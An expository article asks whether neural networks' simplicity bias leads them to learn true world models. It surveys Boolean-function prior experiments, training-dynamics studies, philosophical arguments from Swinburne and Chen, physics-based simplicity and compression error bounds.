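# Does a simplicity bias in neural networks favor true world models?

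## What it would mean for a preference for simplicity to favor truth

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples, and the network then gives outputs for new inputs. Many functions would match the same examples, but trained networks usually compute one of the simpler ones. Researchers call this tendency a simplicity bias.

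Scientists have long deliberately followed a similar rule, Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest hypothesis that accounts for the evidence. Philosophers still disagree about why it works. Simple hypotheses may be more likely to be true, or they may just be safer to predict with. The disagreement also matters for neural networks, because a network may predict well without containing anything that corresponds to the process behind its data.

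### Parameters, functions and representations

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, which are weights that scale the signals passing from one unit to the next and biases that shift them. Together with the architecture (the layout of the units), they fix a function *f* that turns each input *x* into an output *y*. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the example of a digit classifier, where *x* holds the brightness of 784 pixels and *y* holds ten confidences, one per digit. The network computes *y* in stages, so *f*(*x*) = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)). The output of *f*₁ is the network's internal representation of the input.

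Networks can compute the same function with different parameters and different internal representations. In a two-layer linear network with output W₂W₁*x*, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and W₁*x* is the internal representation. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation to QW₁*x* but leaves every output the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes how much the representation can vary in this way. In one demonstration, a network places items in a hierarchy perfectly, with weights chosen so that the items' internal representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. Requiring the smallest weights that fit the task leaves much less freedom, because the training data then determine how similar any two items' representations are. A bias toward simple functions therefore need not constrain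 a network's internals, although a bias toward small weights can.

A finite set of data points does not determine a unique function. If a curve *p*(*x*) passes through the training points at *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, then so does *p*(*x*) + *c*(*x* − *x*₁)(*x* − *x*₂)…(*x* − *x*ₘ) for every number *c*, since the added term is zero at each of those points. These curves differ everywhere else. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of fitting a polynomial with many powers of *x* to points on a straight line. Many choices of coefficients fit the points perfectly. Adding a penalty on the coefficients that grows with the power of *x* favors the straight line, because its coefficients on the higher powers are all zero.

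Wilson's penalty is an inductive bias, meaning anything that leads a learner to pick one function over others that fit the data equally well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that every learner needs an inductive bias, and that a bias that suits some domains will mislead in others. The bias in the polynomial is deliberate, while much of the bias in a neural network is a by-product of the architecture and training procedure.

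### Measures of simplicity

A simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward functions that are simple by some stated measure. The most general measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a given language. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object on a given universal computer. No procedure can compute it in general, but the length of any program that outputs the object is an upper bound, which is why Wilson can use the size of a network's compressed file as a stand-in for the network's Kolmogorov complexity.

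Other measures of simplicity depend on the shape of the function. A smooth function's output changes gradually as the input changes. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures smoothness by following a straight line from one training input to another, adding up all the rises and falls in the output along the way, and averaging over many such lines. Small weights are closely related to smoothness, since in ordinary networks they limit how steeply the output can change. For linear regression with more features than examples, gradient descent started from zero weights provably reaches the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest weights, even though the training objective doesn't penalize large ones.

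Polynomial degree is easier to work with mathematically. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) treats all inputs as bits with the values +1 and −1. Any function of such bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs, and its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. The function *x*₁ + *x*₂ has degree 1. The parity of ten bits (whether the number of −1s is even) is the single product *x*₁*x*₂…*x*₁₀, so it has degree 10.

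These measures often agree. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) found that smoothness, polynomial order and compressibility are closely correlated across networks with random parameters. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proved a link between weight size and program length. For a kind of looped network with limited-precision weights, the smallest total weight that can compute a function, suitably scaled, approaches K/log K as the function's Kolmogorov complexity K grows. But a function can be simple by one measure and complex by another. Parity, for example, has the highest possible polynomial degree but can be described in a few words. Description length also depends on the language used.

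### World models and three grades of success

The data-generating process is the mechanism in the world that produced the training data. For records of tic-tac-toe, it is the game itself. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of states and a mapping from each input to a state. In a board game, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the position on the board. Two lists that lead to the same position map to the same state, so a predictor that relies on positions should treat them alike. It should also be able to distinguish lists that lead to different positions.

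A network has a world model when it contains such a mapping and uses it to predict. The world model is true to the extent that its states and their relations match the data-generating process. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, and Zhang and colleagues accept a representation that recovers the real variables up to a simple change, such as reordering them or flipping their signs. For systems that change over time, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) also requires that predicting the next internal state give the same result as letting the real system change and then encoding the new observation.

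Good output does not establish any of this. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. They look inside the network instead. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. A probe's success is stronger evidence if an equally small model cannot predict the quantity from the raw input, and if changing the internal value changes the output to match.

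A network can succeed in three senses. It can be accurate on new data from the same source as its training data, which machine-learning researchers call generalization. It can stay accurate under distribution shift, when the source of the data changes. Or its internal states can match the structure of the process that generated the data. Kepler's ellipses gave the positions of the planets very precisely, while Newton's laws also gave the forces that produce those positions and answers to problems unrelated to orbits.

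A function can be accurate on data like its training data and still fail on other data, as Zhang and colleagues prove in their setting of hidden bits. In their result, training covers only cases in which few of the hidden bits are −1, testing covers all cases, and the right answer is always +1 or −1. For tasks that meet certain conditions, the lowest-degree function from inputs straight to answers makes no errors on cases like those in training, but its mean squared error over all cases exceeds 1, which is worse than answering 0 every time. A function that first recovers the hidden bits makes no errors on any of the cases. If the network has only that one task to learn, however, the direct function is at least as simple, measured by degree, as the one that recovers the hidden bits.

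### The inference from simplicity to truth

The case for expecting true world models from a simplicity bias runs in three steps:

1. Among the functions that fit their training data, networks tend to settle on simple ones.
2. Among the functions that fit, simple ones predict new data better.
3. Functions that predict well do so by modeling the process that produced the data.

If all of this holds, the bias is truth-conducive, meaning that it makes true conclusions more likely. But each step can fail even if the others hold.

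Whether networks settle on simple functions depends on their design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues found that random networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, computed simple functions at every depth tested. With sine or tanh units, the functions became far more complex as the networks got deeper and their weights got larger.

Whether simple functions predict better depends on the task. In 2025, Teney and colleagues replaced ReLU with activation functions optimized for each dataset. This gained almost nothing on standard image classification but clearly helped on regression tasks, where the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of a single function to good prediction. The classical results concern the capacity of a whole class of functions, meaning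 how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data.

A network that predicts well may not have modeled the real process. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to output gravitational forces. The force law implied by its answers looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one subset of the data to another.

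The terms also shift somewhat in meaning between the steps. "Predict better" normally means accuracy on similar data, while the conclusion concerns structure. The measured simplicity is a property of functions, but a world model is a matter of internal representation. Someone could accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion for either reason.

### An example: regions of a circle

Suppose *n* points on a circle are joined in pairs by straight lines, with no three lines crossing at the same spot inside the circle. One, two, three, four and five points divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, and six points divide it into 31. The obvious rule from the first five counts is that each new point doubles the number of regions, but that rule gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ regions for *n* points, which would be 32 for six.

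The true formula is 1 + C(*n*,2) + C(*n*,4), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. The empty circle is one region, and each new line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line it crosses. There are C(*n*,2) lines, one per pair of points, and C(*n*,4) crossings, because any four points give exactly one pair of lines that cross. For six points, the total is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

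| Points | Regions | Doubling rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 57 | 64 |
| 8 | 99 | 128 |
| 10 | 256 | 512 |
| 20 | 5,036 | 524,288 |

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) entry for these numbers, *Maximal number of regions obtained by joining n points around a circle*, gives an equivalent formula that explains why doubling works up to five points. The count for *n* points is the sum of the first five entries, C(*n*−1,0) through C(*n*−1,4), in a row of Pascal's triangle. The whole row adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Up to five points, the row has no more than five entries, so both rules give the same total. At six points, the row has a sixth entry, a 1, which the doubling rule wrongly includes.

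Doubling gives the right number of regions for circles with up to five points, so counting more such circles would never reveal an error. It is off by one region at six points, by a factor of two at ten and by a factor of about a hundred at twenty. As a description of how the regions form, it is already wrong at the third point. Doubling suggests that each new point cuts every region in two, but the third point splits the region on its side into three and leaves the other whole, so the total doubles for a different reason.

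A different measure of simplicity would have given the right answer from the same five numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree four or less passes through them, and it is the true formula, which multiplies out to (*n*⁴ − 6*n*³ + 23*n*² − 18*n* + 24)/24. A bias toward low degree therefore predicts 31, while a bias toward short descriptions, in ordinary notation, predicts 32. The low-degree bias was in a sense lucky, because its answer would have been wrong if the five numbers had been counts of dividing cells. The multiplied-out polynomial also has no separate term for the lines or for the crossings, so someone who knew only that version would be right for any number of points but would not know what the regions come from.

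Some researchers and philosophers think simple functions are more likely to be true because the processes that produce data tend to be simple. Others think simplicity helps prediction without indicating truth, since preferring simple functions can reduce errors even in a complicated world. Still others think the answer depends on the domain and on the language used to measure simplicity.

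## How strongly neural networks prefer simple functions

Proponents of all three positions accept that ordinary networks are biased toward simple functions. But complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a mild bias would have almost no effect. The clearest measurements of the bias's strength come from networks with so few possible inputs that researchers can list them all.

### Functions of seven bits

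Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied Boolean functions, which take a row of bits and return a single bit. Seven input bits make 2⁷ = 128 input patterns. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions (about 3 × 10³⁸). In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network on 64 of the patterns until it got them all right, then tested it on the other 64. The training patterns leave the other answers open, so 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit them perfectly. An unbiased learner, which picks one of these functions at random, gets half of the test patterns wrong on average, whatever the true function is.

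The researchers drew a network's parameters at random from a bell curve, recorded the function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times to find out which functions the network favors before training. How often a function turns up estimates its probability under the prior over functions, which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes it. Some functions turned up again and again. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and the sample would almost certainly contain no repeats. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the frequencies in ordinary networks closely follow a rule that gives the *r*-th most common function a probability of about 1/(89*r*), so the most common function would appear about once in 89 draws.

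The researchers also measured the complexity of each function. They listed the 128 input patterns in order, from 0000000 to 1111111, and wrote down the outputs as a string of 128 bits. To approximate the string's Kolmogorov complexity, they used the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, which cuts the string into pieces, starting a new piece whenever it reaches a pattern that has not occurred before. The complexity is the number of pieces, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times log₂128 = 7. For example, the function that copies its last input gives the string 0101…01. This has three pieces (0, then 1, then one long stretch that repeats what came before), so its complexity is 21. The highest value in a large random sample of strings was 179, which is more than 128 because the method overstates the complexity of irregular strings.

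*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* also reports broadly the same results for two other measures, one based on the balance of 0s and 1s and one on the length of the shortest logical formula of a standard form. These measures were not designed around neural networks, which matters because every predictor has a simplicity bias according to some measure, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out. A claim of simplicity bias is therefore specific only once the measure is fixed.

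### Why a strong preference can still be too weak

There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, because there are 2^K strings of K bits that could serve as their shortest descriptions. Suppose complexities run from 1 to 128 bits. If the prior gives each function a probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets the same total probability, since 2^K × 2^(−K) = 1. If the probability falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the total at level K is proportional to 2^K × 2^(−K/2) = 2^(K/2). That total doubles with every two bits, so the most complex functions have nearly all of the probability.

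| Probability of one function | Total for functions of up to 64 bits | Total for functions of more than 108 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 2^(−K) | 50% | 16% |
| Proportional to 2^(−K/2) | 1 in 4 billion | 99.9% |
| Equal for all functions | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹ | 99.9999% |

Under the 2^(−K/2) prior, a simple 10-bit function is still about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as any particular 128-bit function. But there are so many 128-bit functions that a random draw will almost never be simple.

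Mingard and colleagues could test this because the bias of networks with tanh units depends on the spread (the standard deviation) of their initial weights. When the spread is large, each layer amplifies small differences between inputs, so similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs. In networks with ten layers of 40 units and a spread of 1, the prior fell roughly as 2^(−K), and the functions at each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. At a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but each had a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and nearly all the random networks computed complex functions.

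The difference also appeared in trained networks. The researchers trained each kind of network from 1,000 random starting points on targets of varying complexity. When the target was simple, networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer test errors than networks with a spread of 8. The advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ possible targets, neither would beat the unbiased learner.

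Changing the spread of the weights might affect test errors for reasons unrelated to simplicity. To check, Mingard and colleagues tried to predict the complexity of the trained functions from the prior alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all patterns will get *m* random training examples right with a probability of about (1 − ε)^*m*. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of patterns has about a 0.1% chance of getting 64 examples right. The researchers multiplied these probabilities by the measured prior, and the predictions were close to what training produced for both spreads. This is good evidence that the prior explains most of the difference, at least in networks this small.

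### Simpler than the truth

The function that the strongly biased networks reached most often was usually simpler than the target, while the weakly biased networks usually reached functions more complex than the target.

The counting argument shows how a network can generalize very well and still learn the wrong function. Suppose some function is 7 bits simpler than the target and differs from it on only two of the 128 patterns. In about a quarter of random splits, both of those patterns fall in the test half, so the two functions agree on all the training data. Under a 2^(−K) prior, the simpler function is then 2⁷ = 128 times as likely as the target, so the network will probably learn it and get 62 of the 64 test patterns right.

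Networks also fail to favor some functions that are simple by the Lempel-Ziv measure, so their preference for simple functions is only a general trend. In a smaller system with five inputs, one test function returns 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal. Its string is 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared in 100 million random networks, and trained networks did not generalize well on it. On parity (whether the number of 1s is even), trained networks did worse than random guessing. With seven inputs and 100 training patterns, networks learned both functions well, so enough data can overcome the bias.

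Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with images, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). Larger initial weights and more layers made random networks compute more complex functions, and networks trained with these settings made more errors on new images. When the researchers replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with random ones, which makes the target more complex, the strongly biased networks lost much of their advantage. The image evidence is weaker because an image classifier has too many possible inputs to list. The researchers therefore used a rougher measure of complexity, based on how often a small change to an image changes the label, and could not repeat the full prediction from the prior.

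### Architecture or gradient descent

Researchers still dispute why trained networks end up with simple functions. One explanation is that most parameter settings compute simple functions, so almost any method of fitting the data will find one. The other is that the bias comes from gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. If the bias comes from the architecture instead, as the first explanation implies, it should persist when the training method changes.

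Much of the architectural explanation comes from Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who found in 2019 that random ReLU networks are exponentially biased toward simple Boolean functions, almost regardless of how the parameters are drawn. They had no good way to weaken the bias, though, so some other property could have made the networks accurate. Mingard and colleagues solved this problem by using tanh units, which let them weaken the bias. Some of the same researchers had also reported in 2021 that gradient descent reaches each function about as often as random sampling does when only the networks that fit the training data are kept.

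*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) tested this by drawing random weights until a network fit the training data, then comparing its accuracy on new data with that of networks trained by gradient descent. The randomly drawn networks were less accurate. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones but not the randomly drawn ones, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from training. But drawing weights at random is only practical with very little data, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. Unbiased guessing takes about four billion tries to fit 32 yes-or-no labels, and each further label doubles that number. Yang and colleagues (2026), who used much more data and a method borrowed from physics, found instead that in many of their models, typical networks that fit the data did as well as carefully trained ones.

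Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. They ran a random walk through the weight settings, steering it toward rare combinations of training and test accuracy and correcting for the steering afterward. This gave them the test accuracy of a typical network among all those that fit the training images. Their basic model gave the following results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images (random guessing would score 10%).

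| Training images | Typical fit, MNIST | Gradient descent, MNIST | Typical fit, Fashion-MNIST | Gradient descent, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent added about 30 percentage points to test accuracy with 30 MNIST images but only 13.5 with 600. The gap did not always shrink as the training set grew, and with 600 images it was still between 5 and 14 points across the three models and two datasets. But a typical network that fits 600 digits without gradient descent still gets three quarters of new digits right, so the architecture seems to account for most of the accuracy in these networks once there is a reasonable amount of data. The experiments measured accuracy, not simplicity, but Pakman and colleagues argue that typical fits are accurate because most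 weight settings compute simple functions.

A bias in untrained networks may also disappear during training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate (small adjustments at each step), test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network fit at least 99.5% of its training data. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. With Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each parameter, accuracy varied by only 4.3 points. With a well-tuned version of gradient descent that included a penalty on large weights, accuracy was 94.2% for every initial weight size.

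The training methods that worked best were therefore the ones that removed the effect of the initial weights. This limits what we can conclude about well-trained networks from the Boolean experiments, which mainly compared two sizes of initial weights. An architectural bias is still possible, because all of the initial sizes may lead to equally simple functions when training goes well. Das and colleagues measured accuracy and the size of the weights, but not the complexity of the final functions.

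### Simple patterns first

Gradient descent also has its own simplicity bias, in the order in which it learns. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows how this works in networks that start with very small weights. At first the network behaves as if it had one unit. It finds the best solution that one unit can express, and the error stops falling for a while. Then the network begins to behave as if it had two units, and so on. A solution is simpler in this sense if it needs fewer units, which could be neurons, image filters or attention heads (the parts of a language model that combine information from different words).

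In linear networks, this happens because strong patterns grow faster than weak ones. Suppose the weights for two patterns both start at 0.001, and the second pattern is half as strong as the first. The weights grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the pattern's strength. When the first has grown by a factor of 1,000, to 1, the second has grown by a factor of only √1,000, or about 32, to about 0.03. At that point the network has learned the first pattern but almost nothing of the second. The same architectures can learn smoothly, without these stages, if their initial weights are larger.

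The order in which a network learns patterns also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) credits Vasudeva and colleagues with showing that an idealized version of Muon, a newer method, learns all the patterns at the same speed in linear networks, so it finishes learning the weakest ones first. It is faster than gradient descent but loses this form of simplicity bias.

Realistic networks also learn simple patterns first. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited photographs so that simple statistics, such as the average brightness and color of each pixel, matched those of a different class. To a person, a picture of a dog edited to match the goldfish class still looks like a dog with a reddish tint. Early in training, image classifiers tended to assign the edited pictures to the class whose statistics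 they matched. The effect peaked after about 500 training steps and later faded as the networks came to rely on more complex features.

This evidence is more about the order in which networks learn patterns than about the functions they end up with. A network that learns simple patterns first will stop at a simple function if that function fits the data, but otherwise training continues and the function becomes more complex. The classifiers in the photograph experiment eventually stopped relying on average colors, so what they learned first is weak evidence of how simple their final functions were.

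### Large language models

Researchers can't repeat the Boolean experiments on a large language model, because they can't write out its function as a string and compress it. These models use an architecture called the transformer, and they read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens, so the evidence for large models is more indirect.

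The best evidence from language models concerns the order in which they learn. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made copies of a text collection, altered to preserve the relationships among small groups of tokens but not those among larger groups. Transformers trained on the real text stopped improving on the simple relationships fairly early and went on learning the more complex ones. Belrose and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They tested the models on artificial text that reproduces only how often single tokens or pairs of tokens occur. The models first got better at predicting this text and then got worse, as the image classifiers had. Late in training they improved again, because they had learned to pick up the statistics of a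 text while processing it.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites recent work on small transformers trained on Boolean functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. In that work, the simplicity bias was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn the right function.

Untrained transformers have other biases too. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that they give some tokens probabilities orders of magnitude higher than others, whatever the input. The favored tokens depend on the random starting weights, and traces of the preference last through extensive training, so researchers can use them to identify a model's starting weights. An output that hardly depends on the input is simple, but a preference for arbitrary tokens has nothing to do with the structure of language.

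Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the simplicity bias of untrained networks. Their experiments address why networks with so many parameters generalize at all, but leave open why some generalize much better than others. It is well established that large language models learn simple patterns first, but no one has measured how simple the final function is compared with the alternatives that would fit the same text.

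### Networks compared with people

A preference for simple functions is also different from a preference for simple explanations. Researchers showed 202 people a cluster of ten dots and two shapes, such as a point and a line. The dots were scattered around a hidden center on one of the shapes, and people had to say which shape it was. A line has many places where the center could be, so it can account for more arrangements of dots. An ideal reasoner considers all of those places, including the many that fit the dots badly, and therefore sometimes chooses the point even when the line is slightly closer. People also leaned toward the simpler shape, and with the point and the line they did so more than four times as strongly as the ideal reasoner.

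Another 201 people only had to say which shape was closer to the middle of the dots. Any preference for the simpler shape was a mistake in this task, but people still favored it. Fifty neural networks trained on the same task had almost no preference for the simpler shape, while fifty trained on the original task developed a preference close to the ideal one.

This doesn't contradict the Boolean experiments, because how simple the shapes are is separate from how simple the network's function is. "Pick the closer shape" is a simple rule, and a network can follow it without preferring simple explanations, unless its training rewards that preference.

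## The case that simple functions are likelier to be true

A bias toward simple functions will lead networks to true ones if the truth tends to be simple. Philosophers have defended that assumption for science as a whole. More recently, physicists and machine-learning researchers have defended it for the kinds of data that neural networks learn from.

### Theories that fit the data equally well

The philosopher Richard Swinburne argued in a 1997 lecture, *Simplicity as Evidence of Truth*, that when explanations of a phenomenon are otherwise equally good, the simplest is the most likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* quotes him as calling this "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle". He means that we know it independently of experience and that it doesn't follow from anything more basic.

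Swinburne (2010), in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, supports the principle with pairs of theories that differ only in simplicity. By Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, *r*². In a rival law, the exponent is 2.00000000001. Even if the distance grows a thousandfold, the two predictions differ by less than one part in ten billion, so ordinary measurements fit both. Another rival matches general relativity on every observation so far but switches to different equations tomorrow. Nobody considers these rivals as probable as the originals. Since the data fit both theories in each pair equally well, Swinburne concludes that we judge the originals more probable because they are simpler.

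The same problem arises with neural networks on a huge scale. In the Boolean experiments of Mingard and colleagues, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training patterns. Almost all of them, like the theory that changes tomorrow, are right on the training data but no better than guesses on the other 64 patterns. If Swinburne's principle applies to these functions, the simplest is the most probable, even before anyone has checked those other patterns.

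In *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, Swinburne (2011) applies the simplicity principle directly only to hypotheses that explain something. He adds that the best theory of a narrow subject is the one that makes our theory of the whole world simplest, which may not be the simplest theory of that subject. *Is Simplicity an Adequate Criterion of Theory Choice?* (Göhner, Kaiser and Suhm, 2008) illustrates this with chemistry. A theory with five elements is simpler than one with 118, but not once we combine it with other evidence for many elements.

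A network trained on one narrow dataset has no such wider evidence, so its bias may favor the equivalent of five elements. A large language model learns from text about almost everything, so it comes closer to meeting Swinburne's condition. But its bias is toward simple functions from text to text, and the simplest such function doesn't necessarily correspond to the simplest theory of the world.

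Göhner and colleagues also object that simplicity plays too small a part in how scientists choose theories. Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight counted heavily in favor of general relativity because they conflicted with classical physics. Scientists also rely on theories they already accept to design reliable experiments. This is a good reason to give simplicity less weight than Swinburne does, but it doesn't settle whether simplicity should count when the other evidence is even, as it is when training selects among functions that all fit the data.

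### Laws of nature

Chen (2022), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (final version in *Noûs*, 2025), defends a more careful principle: other things being equal, simpler propositions are likelier to be laws of nature. Chen speaks of laws because "simpler propositions are likelier to be true" contradicts probability theory. For example, every straight line is also a curve of the form *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, with *a* equal to zero. Data are therefore at least as likely to lie on such a curve as on a straight line, although the claim that they lie on a line is simpler. But a proposition can be true without being a law. If the data do lie on a line, both claims are true, and only the one about the line is a candidate for the law. The simpler claim can therefore be likelier to be the law even though it can't be likelier to be true.

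The contradiction doesn't arise for individual functions, because two different functions can't both be right. So it is at least consistent to think that a simple function is more likely to be right than a complex one.

Chen also argues that the value of simplicity goes beyond prediction. In standard electromagnetism, a few short equations describe charged particles and a field that pushes on them. A rival theory replaces the field with an enormously complicated law that specifies what the field's value would have been at every point in space and time. The particles move in the same way in both theories, so no experiment can distinguish them, and preferring one over the other can't improve any prediction. If physicists are justified in believing the standard theory because its laws are simpler, then simplicity must be a guide to what the laws are.

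Two networks can differ in much the same way. Braun and colleagues showed that linear networks can compute the same function using different internal representations. By analogy with Chen's principle, we should favor the network with the simpler internals, and a bias toward small weights does this to some extent.

Simple laws can still produce a very complicated world. Chen's example is the Mandelbrot set, which is defined by a rule that starts from zero and repeatedly squares the current number and adds a complex number *c*. For *c* = −1 this gives 0, −1, 0, −1, repeating forever. For *c* = 1 it gives 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and keeps growing. The set contains every *c* for which the numbers stay bounded, and a picture of it shows new detail at every magnification. Chen imagines a universe in which matter forms this pattern, and suggests that its inhabitants could learn the structure of the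 whole from a part by discovering the rule. A network biased toward smooth functions would have trouble doing this, because the edge of the set is extremely rough. Simple laws help a learner only if it is biased toward the same kind of simplicity.

### Simplicity in physics

Chen doesn't try to explain why laws are simple. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) lists features of physics that make many real datasets much simpler than they could be. The energy functions that physicists use have low polynomial degree. Things interact mostly with their neighbors, which physicists call locality. The same laws apply everywhere, which is a form of symmetry.

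These features greatly reduce how much there is to learn. Imagine 1,000 tiny magnets in a ring, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). At a given temperature, the probability of any arrangement depends on its energy, so someone who knows the energy function can predict how often each arrangement occurs. The table shows how many numbers it takes to specify that function as each restriction is added.

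| Restriction on the energy function | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| None | About 10³⁰¹ |
| Products of at most four magnets | About 42 billion |
| Products of at most two magnets | 500,501 |
| Products of neighboring magnets only | 2,001 |
| The same rule at every position | 3 |

No amount of data would be enough to learn 10³⁰¹ numbers, but learning three is easy. The energy function of the Standard Model, the best current theory of particles, has degree four, and many useful models in physics have degree two. Lin and colleagues also showed that networks need few units to compute such functions. Four hidden units are enough to approximate the product of two inputs to any accuracy.

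This is probably the strongest part of the case, because physicists established these facts without using neural networks. But networks seldom work with the variables in which physics is simple. An image classifier gets pixels, and low-degree interactions between particles don't guarantee a low-degree relationship between pixels and the word "dog". Sterkenburg and colleagues cite an argument by Batterman and Woodward that photographs have higher-order correlations, which are patterns that appear only when several pixels are considered together. Text is even further removed from the physics than pixels are.

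### Data that compress

Machine-learning researchers can avoid this difficulty by measuring the simplicity of the data directly. Few strings of bits can be compressed much, because fewer than 2^(*n*−*k*) programs are more than *k* bits shorter than an *n*-bit string. So fewer than one *n*-bit string in 2^*k* has a program that short. If the labels in a dataset were random bits, the chance of compressing them by more than 100 bits would be less than 1 in 10³⁰. Labels that compress that much are therefore almost certainly not random.

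Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in a position paper on Kolmogorov complexity and inductive bias, used this idea to argue that real data and neural networks both tend toward low complexity. They found that an architecture designed for images could also compress datasets from unrelated domains, and that language models tended to generate low-complexity sequences even with random weights. The trained models are now several generations old, but the result for random weights fits what Mingard and colleagues found for Boolean functions. Building on this work, Wilson recommends a general approach to learning that uses a very flexible network, requires it to fit the data, and biases it toward simple solutions.

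In the ideal case for a simplicity bias, the true function would be drawn at random from some prior, and the network would select among the functions that fit the data according to the same prior. If one of those functions had 90% of the remaining probability, it would be the true one 90% of the time, and the network would learn it 90% of the time. Showing that data are compressible is much weaker than showing this match, because a dataset can compress well even if the network doesn't favor its true function.

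### Error bounds for individual networks

Compression also gives a mathematical guarantee about how well a network will predict. Before seeing any data, give every function *f* a weight *w*(*f*), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. Then draw *n* training examples at random. For any single function, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). If we choose ε separately for each function so that this chance equals δ × *w*(*f*), the chances for all the functions add up to at most δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function therefore satisfies

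true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/*w*(*f*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

If a network that compresses to *L* bits has weight 2^(−*L*), networks that compress to fewer bits get better guarantees. The table below shows the results for 50,000 training images in ten classes, with δ = 1%.

| Compressed size of the network | Most that the true error can exceed the training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8.4 percentage points |
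| 10,000 bits | 26.3 points |
| 100,000 bits | 83.3 points |
| 166,096 bits | No guarantee (over 100 points) |

The last row is the space needed to store 50,000 random labels. A network that has memorized random labels can almost never be compressed much below that size, so the formula correctly gives it no guarantee. Ordinary networks have millions of parameters and are far too large to get a useful bound without compression, but Lotfi and colleagues (2022) compressed trained networks enough to get informative bounds. Wilson treats such bounds as a large part of the explanation for why neural networks generalize.

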